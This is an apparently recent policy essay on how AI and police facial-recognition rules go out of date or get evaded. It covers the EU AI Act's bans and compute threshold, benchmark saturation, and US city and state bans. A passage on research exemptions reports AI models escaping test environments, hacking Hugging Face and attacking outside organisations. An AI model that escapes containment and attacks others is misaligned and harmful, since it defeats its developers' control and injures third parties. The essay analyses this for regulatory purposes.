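The ban excludes realistic pictures of a partly undressed person if they reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity, so a tool that generates a realistic picture of a colleague in her underwear may be lawful under the AI Act. The ban also excludes cartoonish depictions, and presumably sexual stories about real people, unless a court decides that text is "similar material" to images, video and audio. The recital addresses several of these cases explicitly, so most of the exclusions are deliberate. But a victim may see little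 difference between underwear and nudity, and if people start abusing the gap, the EU will need another amendment.

At first, nudification apps were covered neither by the list of category bans nor by the harm-based bans on manipulation and exploitation, which did not apply because the apps do not manipulate their victims. A broader harm test would have covered them without amendment, but only if it counted this kind of injury. The FTC's unfairness test, for instance, does not ordinarily count emotional distress.

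The 2026 wording should age better than the original list because it names an output instead of a tool, and drafters can copy this approach. A ban on "nudification apps" would have been out of date by the time it passed, because chatbots and AI agents asked to edit photographs can produce the same material. A ban on producing that material without consent applies whichever tool is used.

### Does the measurement stop tracking the harm?

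The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations can become too high or too low. Developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a model below the threshold today may be as capable as one that was above it when the Act passed. Computing power also gets cheaper, so a company may cross the threshold with a model that is unremarkable by then.

To illustrate how quickly a computing threshold could become outdated, suppose developers need half as much computing power each year to reach a given level of capability. After three years, they could match a model trained at Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations with 10^25 ÷ 2³ = 1.25 × 10^24, an eighth as many. California's threshold is ten times higher, but after about 3.3 years developers could match a model trained at that threshold without exceeding Europe's.

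Computing power used outside a model's own training can also improve its performance. A model can do better by working longer on each answer, and a small model can learn from a larger one's output. The threshold counts only the computing power used in training, so it will tend to understate what such models can do.

The AI Act lets a provider above the numerical threshold contest its status, and Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent. This is sensible drafting, because the threshold settles easy cases with little effort and a judgement about capability can correct it in both directions. Without such correction, a threshold would probably start misclassifying models within a few years.

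A threshold based on computing power never worked for some harms. A small image model can produce nude pictures of real people, and the harm to them is no smaller because the model took little computing power to train. Computing power is a plausible proxy for a model's ability to help with weapons or large cyberattacks, where only the strongest models add much danger, but not for abuse that small models can already do well.

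#### Tests that run out

Tests that measure capability directly can go out of date even faster than indirect measures. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. Humans could solve all of them, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to results that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

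Suppose a legislature had reacted to the March results by requiring extra safety checks for any model that scored above 75%. No model was close to that score then, and lawmakers might have expected the threshold to be useful for years. Eight months later, Astra scored 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models but only 70.3% on the standard one, so it would have been above or below the threshold depending on which set-up the tester used. Its developer would have had a strong reason to argue for the set-up that gave the lower score. Once several models reach 100%, the test can't distinguish between them.

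Face recognition has similar problems. Singal (2026), in *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening*, reports that the leading programs' scores on the older tests are converging. Image quality scores, another proxy, are meant to warn users that a photograph is too poor to match. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports tests by NIST and others in which poor scores did not always predict a failure to match, because the software can now match worse photographs. A law that banned searches below a fixed quality score might have prevented many errors when it passed, but would now block some good matches. It might still prevent some false positives, which are a different error from a failure to match.

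NIST can adapt to new capabilities better than a statute could, because it can revise its tests without asking a legislature. It recently set a minimum accuracy that new software must reach before it can enter its face recognition search test (Singal (2026), in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). A drafter who needs a measurement can name an institution and require the current version of its test. However, the institution then controls part of the law, and a change it makes for scientific reasons could put a product out of compliance overnight.

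Category bans and general harm tests have both held up better than these numbers. A ban on scraping faces does not depend on any model's score, and a test of "substantial injury" can apply to a harm that nobody had heard of when the legislature wrote the test. Rules that use numbers therefore need the quickest updates.

### How quickly can someone repair the rule?

In the EU, the speed of repair depends on which part of the Act is out of date.

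| Method | Who decides | What it can change | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New legislation | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Anything, including the list of bans | Under a year for nudification, with a bill already in progress |
| Delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | The computing threshold and the high-risk list, among others | An objection period of three months, or six if extended, plus drafting |
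| Guidelines | The Commission | Nothing binding, only its own interpretation | As fast as the Commission can consult and write |
| Court ruling | A court, once somebody brings a case | The accepted meaning of general words | Often years |

The Act requires the Commission to review the list of bans every year, but the review cannot change the list. The Commission reported on its 2026 review in May, the same month legislators agreed on the nudification ban, so the outcry over Grok probably did more than the review to bring about the ban. An annual review is still useful when there is no scandal, because it makes the Commission collect evidence and gives campaigners a regular date to submit theirs.

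Delegated acts are rules that the legislature allows the Commission to make on its own. The amended Article 97 lists the provisions the Commission can change this way, and Parliament or the Council can withdraw the power at any time. Article 5 is not on the list, so outlawing a practice takes a vote, while the Commission can adjust a number that engineers have made obsolete. This division is reasonable on the whole. Letting the Commission add bans itself would be quicker, but that power could come with a power to remove them quickly. The Commission can already move the computing threshold in either direction, so a future Commission could raise it and release some models from their duties.

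Guidelines are the most flexible method but also the weakest. The Commission plans to revise its guidelines on the original bans based on practical experience, enforcement and court decisions (Privacy Laws & Business' *EU issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*), but it cannot use them to ban a practice that Article 5 does not cover.

Courts can update a general clause without new text, which is the main reason to expect harm tests to last. The FTC still uses statutory language from 1938 against AI companies. But judges have to wait for a case. Illinois passed its biometric privacy law in 2008, and the state's highest court didn't settle whether a person without an injury could sue until 2019, so companies had to guess in the meantime. If an AI product lasts two years, a ruling may come long after people have stopped using it.

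A general clause already applies when a new abuse begins, so the first victims may eventually have a remedy, even if a court takes years to confirm that the clause covers the abuse. A new ban normally applies only from its start date. The people whom Grok's users digitally undressed in early 2026 therefore cannot rely on a ban that began in December of that year, and have to turn to criminal law, data protection law or their national courts.

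## Police facial recognition under bans and under tests

San Francisco and Austin both banned their police from using face recognition, but officers in the two cities then asked other forces to run at least 18 searches for them. Virginia allowed the technology on conditions, and its police forces reported no searches for 2023 and 2024. The figures differ because journalists looked for searches in the two cities, while Virginia relied on police to report their own. Official figures are therefore a poor guide to which kind of rule restrains police better.

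American governments have put this one tool under several different rules, so it is easier to compare rules here than for most AI practices.

| Place | What the rule forbade | What police did next | What police reported | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Any use by city departments, from 2019 | Asked other agencies for at least 5 searches | Nothing, according to a former district attorney | The ban appears to remain, but the city is expanding police surveillance |
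| Austin | Use by city employees, including use of results, with exceptions, from 2020 | Asked a suburban force for 13 searches | Nothing until a newspaper investigated | The city said in 2024 that it was investigating |
| New Orleans | Any police use, from 2020 | Received live alerts from a private camera network | Denied using the software for years before the ban | The council allowed use in investigations in 2022, and police paused the live alerts in 2025 |
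| Virginia | Use by local and campus police without express permission in a statute, from 2021 | At least 3 forces used it once the state allowed it | Nothing for 2023 and 2024 | Conditional permission began in 2022 and expired in July 2026 |
| Detroit | Arrests based only on a match, from 2024 | Agreed to audit cases back to 2017 | Regular figures to a civilian board | Police need independent evidence before a line-up |

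Only Detroit's rules resulted from a claim that someone had been harmed. Virginia's conditions were a list of permitted uses and an accuracy score used as a proxy for harm, so an officer could break them without hurting anyone.

### Searches by neighbouring forces

The evidence about San Francisco and Austin comes from a 2024 Washington Post investigation, which Biometric Update summarised in *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition*. San Francisco's police asked a regional intelligence centre to run some searches and the police in neighbouring Daly City to run others, but none succeeded. Austin's police turned to the nearby suburb of Leander, where the police had access to Clearview AI. Austin officers emailed a Leander colleague directly, and he usually emailed back the results. Some of Austin's 13 searches led to arrests.

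Both cities' rules seem to cover this. San Francisco's ordinance forbids departments to run face recognition software or obtain results from it, and its exception for accidental receipt can hardly apply to results that an officer requested. Austin bars its employees from using "information obtained" from the technology, with exceptions that might have covered some of the requests. The weakness was that nobody was checking whether police complied. Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney, said, "Police are using it but not saying they are using it."

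Defence lawyers, who often expose police misconduct, are badly placed to expose facial recognition searches that break a ban. Police treat a match as a lead and do not present it as evidence, and in many places prosecutors do not have to tell a defendant that software produced the lead. A ban could address this by requiring prosecutors to disclose any search, whoever ran it.

If 13 is close to the true number of requests, Austin's ban worked fairly well, because a large city's police investigate thousands of crimes a year and these officers asked for help only a handful of times. If the newspaper found only the requests that happened to be recorded in emails, the ban may have done little. To tell which is true, we would need to know how often Austin's police ran facial recognition searches before 2020. The arrests are also hard to interpret, since we don't know whether police had the right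 people or could have found them by other means.

San Francisco has since become more permissive of police surveillance in general, a change Sturm (2026) describes in *How SF Went From Restricting Police Surveillance to Expanding It*. In March 2024 its voters passed Proposition E, which lets police try a new surveillance technology for up to a year before the Board of Supervisors approves a policy for it. In July, Bultman (2026) reported in *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* that the supervisors were about to consider a bill that would reduce oversight of surveillance technology.

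The face recognition ban depends on supervisors, reporters and city staff being able to find out what police are doing, so a general cut in oversight would weaken it even if its wording stayed the same. Campaigners who want to defend a ban should therefore watch the reporting rules around it as closely as the ban itself.

### New Orleans and the private cameras

New Orleans passed its ban a month after a local news site reported that police had used face recognition despite years of denials, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*. The ban lasted less than two years. In July 2022, with violent crime at its worst since Hurricane Katrina, the council voted 4–2 to let police use the software in investigations, the trade magazine SDM reported.

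The council then drafted a safeguard requiring police to get approval from a judge or magistrate commissioner before requesting a search, much as the EU requires prior authorisation for live identification. The city's criminal court judges objected that they needed to understand the technology better first, so the council dropped the requirement and instead urged the court to receive information about searches. The weakened ordinance passed 6–0, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). Drafters who want judges to supervise a tool should consult them first, because a council cannot easily make a court do the work.

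Meanwhile, Project NOLA, a private nonprofit, was running a system that went well beyond searches in investigations. Schirm (2025) reported for the local television station WDSU that Project NOLA has more than 5,000 cameras in the city, about 200 of them with face recognition. Bolts, a magazine about local politics and criminal justice, reported that the nonprofit buys and places the cameras, maintains the database of suspects and monitors the footage from an office on a university campus. When the system matched a face to someone in the database, it sent an alert to police officers' phones.

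Live facial recognition alerts had been running in New Orleans since 2022, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused them in April 2025 over doubts about their legality, and the Washington Post described the arrangement in May. Sarah Whittington of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Louisiana told Michigan Public (2025) that it broke the city's ordinance, which allowed face recognition but not live face recognition from a third party. The director of the nonprofit that provided the alerts said he had been open about the arrangement from the start.

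The pause covered only the alerts. *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*, from the security professionals' association ASIS International, notes that the manhunt for ten men who escaped from the city's jail in May 2025 still used Project NOLA's cameras. The nonprofit could also keep scanning faces, because the ordinance regulates the police, not private camera owners. Project NOLA is also outside public records law, as Biometric Update pointed out, so a resident cannot use a records request to find out whether she is on its list.

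New Orleans police used face recognition before the city's ban and denied it. After the council relaxed the rules in 2022, officers accepted alerts that the new rules apparently did not allow. This is evidence against the argument, sometimes made for replacing a ban with conditions, that police will then use the tool openly instead of secretly. Perhaps the 2022 rules were still too strict for what officers wanted, but that reasoning could justify relaxing almost any rule that police break.

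After the exposure, the city considered relaxing its rules again. Kirkpatrick asked the council to restore live alerts and told its criminal justice committee that police had seen their benefit, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*. She also supported a live system run by the city without Project NOLA. The draft ordinance would have let either the police or a private operator scan public places and send alerts, but would have barred use of the data for immigration enforcement (Biometric Update's *New Orleans to vote on nation’s first real-time facial recognition policing program*). *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, treated the proposal as authorising Project NOLA's system to continue.

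The council delayed its decision in September 2025, and the 2022 rules seem to still be in force. A year later New Orleans refused to take part in a $300 million federal grant programme for high-tech policing, as Ludwig (2026) reported in *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police*. This is some sign that the city has become warier, though the programme was not specifically about face recognition.

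### Virginia's ban, permission and ban

Virginia's 2021 law stopped local and campus police from buying or deploying face recognition unless a statute expressly authorised it, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *HB2031* (2021). The legislature could allow particular uses later, but only if the police force had exclusive control of the technology and anyone who wanted the data needed a warrant. The law did not cover the State Police.

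A year later the legislature narrowly replaced the ban with a list of permitted uses. The House of Delegates defeated the bill 46–53 on 3 March 2022, agreed to reconsider it the same day and passed an amended version 54–42 six days later. It then tied 49–49 on the governor's changes before accepting them 50–46 on a second vote, according to LegiScan's *VA SB741* (2022). The Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) calls the result the country's most stringent law regulating police use of the technology. The association represents companies that sell security technology, so it had reason to prefer strict limits to a ban.

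The list has fourteen authorised uses, set out in the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*. They include identifying victims, witnesses, missing people, the dead and anyone in lawful detention. The first covers anybody whom police reasonably suspect of a crime, however minor, so the list ruled out little ordinary detective work. The stricter limits were elsewhere in the law:

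- Police could not track an identified person through public places in real time.
- They could not build a database of faces from live video.
- They could not use a match to establish probable cause in an application for a warrant, although a defendant could use one as evidence of innocence.
- An operator who ran an unauthorised search committed a misdemeanour, and the force had to dismiss anyone who did it twice.

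The law also required forces that used the technology to publish yearly figures, including how many searches they ran, how many produced a lead and how many leads closed a case. Legislators wanted a state agency to analyse these figures and recommend improvements by November 2025. The agency had no figures to analyse because no police force had reported any use for 2023 or 2024, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025).

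The department therefore sent a survey to 199 local and campus police departments and got 154 usable answers. Three departments said they had used face recognition in those two years. Two of them had withheld their figures to protect continuing investigations, which the law allowed, and the third did not know it had to report. The survey counted searches by other agencies, so it should have caught the kind of request that Austin's officers made, if the person who filled in the form knew about it. It did not go to sheriffs' offices, which do the policing in most of Virginia's counties.

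The official figures did not show whether a force had never used the technology, had withheld its numbers or did not know it had to report them. A small change to the rule could fix this. Every force would file a return, even if the answer was zero, and any force that withheld figures would say so and publish them when the case closed.

Virginia's police forces mostly stayed away from facial recognition for reasons that had little to do with the law. Of the 151 that had not used it, 132 had never considered it. When the department asked those 132 why, 67 cited a lack of money, 57 had never thought about it and 37 lacked staff. Only eight mentioned difficulty in complying with the state's policy or reporting guide. One agency complained of uncertainty, writing, "I will not expend tax dollars on unknown moves by the legislature." Another said it could get access through partner agencies if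 it needed to.

As far as anybody knows, face recognition did not spread to every police force in Virginia in the two years after the state lifted its ban, which weakens the popular claim by opponents of permission that it would. Most of these forces did not want the technology enough to pay for it, which weakens supporters' claim that a ban deprives police of an important tool. Small departments are probably the least likely to want it, though, so the same law might have had more effect in a state with several forces the size of Detroit's.

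The Virginia State Police are a useful check because they already had facial recognition software. They ran no searches from 2022 through 2024 and stopped using their system in March 2024. They reported no searches for 2025 and had not replaced the system, according to their *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* (2026).

#### After July 2026

Virginia's 2022 law was set to expire on 1 July 2026. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a training document for prosecutors and police, includes the expiry and lists no replacement among that year's new laws. The 2021 ban applies to campus police again, in the same words, according to the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*. The 2021 act, *VA HB2031* (LegiScan), put local police under the same rule, so the ban should apply to them again too.

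The State Police seem to have ended up with no specific rule, which is probably not what anyone wanted. The original ban never covered them, and the conditions that did have expired. Unless the legislature acts first, neither the fourteen uses nor the duty to publish figures would apply to any new system they bought.

An expiry date makes legislators reconsider a rule, but it also determines what happens if they do nothing. Virginia's default was a return to the old ban, a sensible choice for people who had accepted the permission reluctantly. The default could equally have been permanent permission without the conditions. A drafter should write out the law as it will stand on the day after expiry, for every agency it covers, and check that somebody would vote for it.

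### What the 98% rule leaves out

From 2022 to 2026 Virginia's police could use only software that had shown "at least 98 percent true positives" in a test by NIST, the federal standards agency. This allowed the software to miss 2% of the people it should have found, about ten times as many as the best programs missed in 2018. The larger problem was that the rule set no limit on false positives.

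If police run 1,000 searches, half of them for people who are in the database, software that just meets the rule finds 490 of those 500 people (98%). In the other 500 searches, the right answer is "nobody". Software can comply with the rule whether its false-positive rate in those searches is 1% or 30%. At 1%, police get 5 wrong leads. At 30%, they get 150, so 23% of their 640 leads point to the wrong person.

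The result also depends on how many suspects are in the database to begin with.

| False-positive rate | Wrong leads if 500 of 1,000 are in the database | Share of all leads | Wrong leads if 100 of 1,000 are in the database | Share of all leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 1% | 9 | 8% |
| 10% | 50 | 9% | 90 | 48% |
| 30% | 150 | 23% | 270 | 73% |

Virginia's software list shows that this gap exists in practice. The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) approved programs based on true positives, and its list has the heading "R=1, T=0". This appears to mean that a search counted as a success if the right person ranked first among the candidates, with no minimum score for a match. The software would therefore always return a candidate, so in the example police would get 1,000 leads, 490 right and 510 wrong.

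The department also accepted either of two NIST tests. A program could qualify with 98% on at least five sets of photographs in the one-to-one test, which checks whether two pictures show the same person, or on three sets in the one-to-many test, which searches a database. Detectives search databases, so a program could get on the list without meeting the standard on the task police would use it for.

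The statute also required the software to show "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender, but neither the statute nor the directive put a number on "minimal". The statute required a score of 98% only in "one or more datasets relevant to the application". The official summary of the bill described a stricter requirement, a score of 98% "across all demographic groups", and the 2026 training document for police repeats that description. Legislators who read only the summary may have thought they were voting for a guarantee of equal accuracy.

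An accuracy test also does not check where the pictures came from. Clearview AI's software is on Virginia's approved list, although the company built its database through the kind of scraping that the EU now bans.

The rule could be repaired by requiring software to find at least 98% of the people who are in the database, while producing a false lead in no more than 1% of searches for people who are not. The test would be one-to-many, on images like those that police use, and at the same cut-off score that the police force uses. Without the last condition, a program could pass the test at one cut-off score and be used at another. The best programs would easily meet the 1% limit, at least on good photographs.

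Human checks reduce the number of wrong leads but don't eliminate them. Virginia's model policy had to include confirmation by a second examiner. If that examiner threw out 80% of the wrong leads and 5% of the right ones, the 150 wrong leads in the first example would fall to 30 and the 490 right ones to about 466, so 6% of the remaining leads would be wrong. With only 100 suspects in the database, the same examiner would leave 54 wrong leads and 93 right ones. The 80% and 5% rates are invented, and a real examiner might do worse, because the software picks out people who look like the suspect.

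### Detroit after a wrongful arrest

Detroit never banned face recognition. Its current limits on the technology come largely from the case of Robert Williams, whom police arrested in January 2020, in front of his wife and young daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A face recognition search of a blurry security image had returned his old driving licence photograph. Police then showed a line-up of photographs to a security contractor who had seen only footage of the theft, and she picked Williams.

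Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024. It paid him $300,000 and agreed to new rules, which a federal court can enforce for four years:

- Police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face recognition result.
- They may not go straight from a face recognition lead to a photo line-up, but must first have independent evidence that links the person to the crime.
- They must train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
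- They must audit the cases since 2017 in which they used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

Of these, the line-up rule is the most useful to drafters elsewhere. Software searches millions of faces for the one most like the culprit. If it picks an innocent person, that person will probably look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up, so the witness is likely to pick the same face. The witness's choice then seems to confirm the match but mostly repeats its mistake. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a software match followed by a photo line-up. The department already had a policy that a match was only a lead.

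Virginia's statute barred police from including a match in a warrant application, but it did not mention line-ups. Police could have put the person the software suggested in a line-up and cited the witness's choice in the application instead.

James Craig, Detroit's police chief at the time of Williams's arrest, said in 2020 that the software on its own would name the wrong person 95 to 97% of the time. A program can be wrong that often in practice and still satisfy Virginia's rule. If it finds 98% of people in the database, always names someone, and only 1 suspect in 20 is in the database, then 0.05 × 0.98 = 4.9% of its answers are right and 95.1% are wrong. Poor security footage probably explains part of Craig's figure, since a database that includes driving licences covers most adults and so probably contains more than 1 suspect in 20.

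The lawsuit had the usual strengths and weaknesses of a harm test. Lawyers had spent years establishing what went wrong, so the resulting rules fit it very closely, but they came more than four years after the arrest and bind only one city. They also depended on police letting slip to Williams during his interrogation that they had used a computer. Someone whose lead came from a neighbouring force's software might never find out. The settlement does nothing for people who, like Williams, object to facial recognition searches even when they identify the right person.

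By 2024, police use of face recognition had led to the wrongful arrest of at least seven Americans, six of them Black, according to a Washington Post investigation. Three of the arrests were in Michigan. These are only the cases that came to light, and nobody knows how many searches police have run, so an error rate can't be calculated from them.

### Effects on crime and arrests

There is little research on whether police facial recognition reduces crime. The most relevant study, *Police Facial Recognition Applications and Violent Crime Control in U.S. Cities* (Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, 2024), covers 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. It found that violent crime and homicide rates fell relative to those in other cities after police adopted the technology, and it found no sign that the technology widened racial gaps in arrests for violent crime.

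Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose the homicide rate falls from 20 to 15 per 100,000 in cities that adopt the software, and from 12 to 10 in cities that don't. The first group's rate fell by 5 and the second's by 2, so the software's estimated effect is the extra drop of 3. This estimate is right only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. A police department that buys face recognition may also be buying cameras, hiring analysts or opening a crime centre, and the estimate would include some of the effect of those changes.

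Owning the software is also a poor measure of using it. The Virginia State Police had a system for years and ran no searches, while Austin banned its police from using one and they still got results from Leander's police. Random mistakes like these would tend to make the software's effect look smaller than it is, so the errors do not all bias the finding in the same direction. I would treat the finding as a reason to take the benefits seriously, but I would not use its figure in legislation.

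An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Facial Recognition Systems in Policing and Racial Disparities in Arrests* (2022), compared more than a thousand cities and found a wider gap between Black and white arrest rates where police used face recognition. Its data came mostly from a single point in time, so it could not rule out that cities with wider gaps were more likely to buy the software. That may be why the two studies' findings on race differ, though they also looked at different sets of arrests.

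Neither study can settle the choice between a ban and conditional permission. The later study's data end in 2020, when most American bans were new or had not yet passed, so it compares cities with and without the software rather than cities under different rules. Homicides in New Orleans fell sharply after 2022, when the live alerts started, but they also fell in many American cities without live face recognition, so the drop is weak evidence that the alerts worked.

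## How to find the ways around each kind of rule

Austin's police got round their city's face recognition ban by asking a suburban force to run searches for them. A drafter can find many routes like this before a rule passes by going through its conditions one at a time:

1. List every fact that someone must establish before the rule applies.
2. Beside each fact, write down who decides it or holds the evidence for it.
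3. If that is the person the rule is meant to restrain, look for the cheapest change that would alter the fact without helping the people affected.
4. Ask who else would notice the change.

With a category ban, the fact is usually whether something fits a definition. With a harm-based test, it is usually a measurement.

### Bans: who controls the definition

#### Live or recorded

The EU's ban on live face recognition by police applies only when several conditions are met. Police cannot easily change the fact that they are police or that a street is a public place, but they decide when to run a search.

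That decision could matter a great deal in Hungary. On 17 March 2025, members of the governing majority submitted a bill to ban assemblies that might breach the country's law against LGBTQI "propaganda", fine people who attended, and let police identify them with face recognition. Parliament passed it within a day, to take effect on 15 April, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Legislative bullying of protesters* (2025). Police could previously use the technology only for infractions that carried a custodial sentence. The new law covered every infraction, even jaywalking, as the campaign group ECNL points out in *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act*.

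A European Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the law's legality under the AI Act would depend on whether police searched live or after the event. Live searches for people at a banned march would be illegal, because none of the exceptions to the Act's ban fits. Searches of recorded footage would count as high-risk, and the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027. The difference is small for someone deciding whether to go to a Pride march, because she can expect a fine whether the software matches her face during the march or days later.

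Campaigners argue that the Hungarian system counts as live. *Legal analysis*, by the digital rights network EDRi, concludes that the law violates the ban. ECNL and two other groups asked the Commission to open infringement proceedings, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed pride event challenged*. The Act treats a search after a "limited short delay" as live, but it doesn't say how long that is. If police upload footage during a march and get the names an hour later, each side could argue its case on whether the search was live.

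The government also controlled what counts as an offence. Under the AI Act, suspicion of any crime is enough to justify identifying people from recordings, as the campaign group AlgorithmWatch complains in *As of February 2025* (2025). A legislature can therefore make attendance an offence, and those who attended can then be identified. The three groups reply that EU law still protects people whom a government has declared to be offenders. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Euronews that the plan would also clearly breach data protection law.

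Wachter thinks the legislators should also have banned identification from recordings made in public places. A narrower fix would forbid police to identify people at assemblies, whether live or from recordings, except for listed serious crimes. If legislators want to keep the distinction between live and later identification, they could at least make police log when they recorded each face and when they searched for it, so that a court can check the times.

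#### The word "solely"

The ban on predicting crime covers only predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality. Police and their suppliers choose what goes into a prediction, so they have almost complete control over whether it meets that condition.

Suppose a police force scores residents out of 100 on a profile of their age, debts and address. It then adds a second score for recorded complaints, which are verifiable, and gives it 5% of the weight. A man with a profile score of 90 and one trivial complaint, worth 10, gets 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 10 = 86. A man with a profile score of 40 and many serious complaints, worth 100 in total, gets 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 100 = 43. The force would watch the first man because of his profile, but it could say that the score doesn't rest solely on profiling.

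A court might not accept that. EU data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and the German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it made no such decisions because it only supplied scores and lenders made the decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the score counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same approach would catch the 5% trick, though only after somebody had obtained the weights and brought a case. A drafter could avoid the wait by replacing "solely" with "mainly", or by testing whether the person's result would have been much the same without the verifiable facts.

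#### National security

The AI Act's exclusion for national security covers only systems used exclusively for that purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum cites an example from the Commission's guidelines, in which a company sells one identification system for both law enforcement and national security and so must comply with the Act. The company could respond by selling intelligence agencies a separate version under a separate contract.

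An outsider would then struggle to find out whether an agency was running searches for ordinary police, as Leander's officers did for Austin's. Such searches should end the system's exclusive use and bring it back under the Act, but the evidence would normally be secret, which is probably why this route has no case as well documented as Hungary's. AlgorithmWatch argues that governments should have to justify the exclusion case by case under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which would give a court a role.

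A European company may also sell a banned system to customers outside the EU. According to Wachter, the negotiators discussed closing this gap but did not.

#### Research and testing

Article 2 of the AI Act contains two research exemptions. One covers AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The other covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Both exemptions apply to the whole Act, including the bans, but the first big dispute about them concerns the duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

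In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Google reported a similar incident with a Gemini model in September, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. The European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, and on 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission says it is still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The maximum fine would be 3% of a company's yearly sales.

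Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act plainly does not apply to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer has put an agent into service when it escapes. A Commission official said, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but disagreed about escapes, saying that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

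The Commission's position is unclear. It also told Soares that developers' duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the main training run. If so, a company that tests a dangerous model in a badly sealed environment has already broken the rules, even if nothing gets out. On the official's account, the duty to prevent escapes would begin only after one had happened.

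Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, suggests another way to decide such cases, by asking whether the company had already begun to use the model. Under the Act, a developer puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its own use, so letting staff work with a model before its release may end the testing exemption. Companies often give staff this early access. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

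Pistillo also thinks that the scientific exemption is narrow, because it covers only systems built solely for science and excludes research aimed at improving a product. To separate the two kinds of research, he borrows from the EU's law on chemicals, which has looser rules for scientific work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. He admits that the comparison may not carry over to AI, since some pure science is done on a huge scale, but an agent that has got out onto the internet is hardly under controlled conditions.

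On Pistillo's reading, the outcome depends on who was using the model, and for what, on the day it escaped. The companies hold that evidence, which may be why the AI Office was not satisfied with the documents they volunteered. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny*, an article about medical AI, mentions three hypothetical ways to exploit the exemption deliberately, none of which sounds difficult: deploying a system offshore, feeding live data into a simulation, and splitting a model across several systems.

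Legislators could fix the exemption by ending it whenever a system affects someone outside the test who has not agreed to take part, regardless of what the developer calls its work. They would also need a separate rule requiring developers to contain dangerous models during tests, since otherwise the law would still apply only after the damage was done.

### Harm tests: who controls the measurement

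New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates the same ratios as under the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The law is therefore weaker than a harm test. However, a harm test for hiring would need the same measurements, and researchers have studied how employers produce them.

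#### Deciding whether the law applies

The law applies if the tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer that gives 33% of the weight to the software, 33% to an interview and 34% to experience can say that the law does not apply, and nobody outside the company sees the weights.

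Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audits. Some of the other 373 may have ignored the law, but others may use no such tool or may have decided that theirs falls outside the definition. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell these employers apart, a problem that Virginia's police figures also had.

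A later, wider search did not find many more. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for *Auditing the Audits* and had collected 44 audit reports by November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, although an industry report said more than 98% of these companies use applicant tracking software. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap does not measure evasion. Some employers also replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared.

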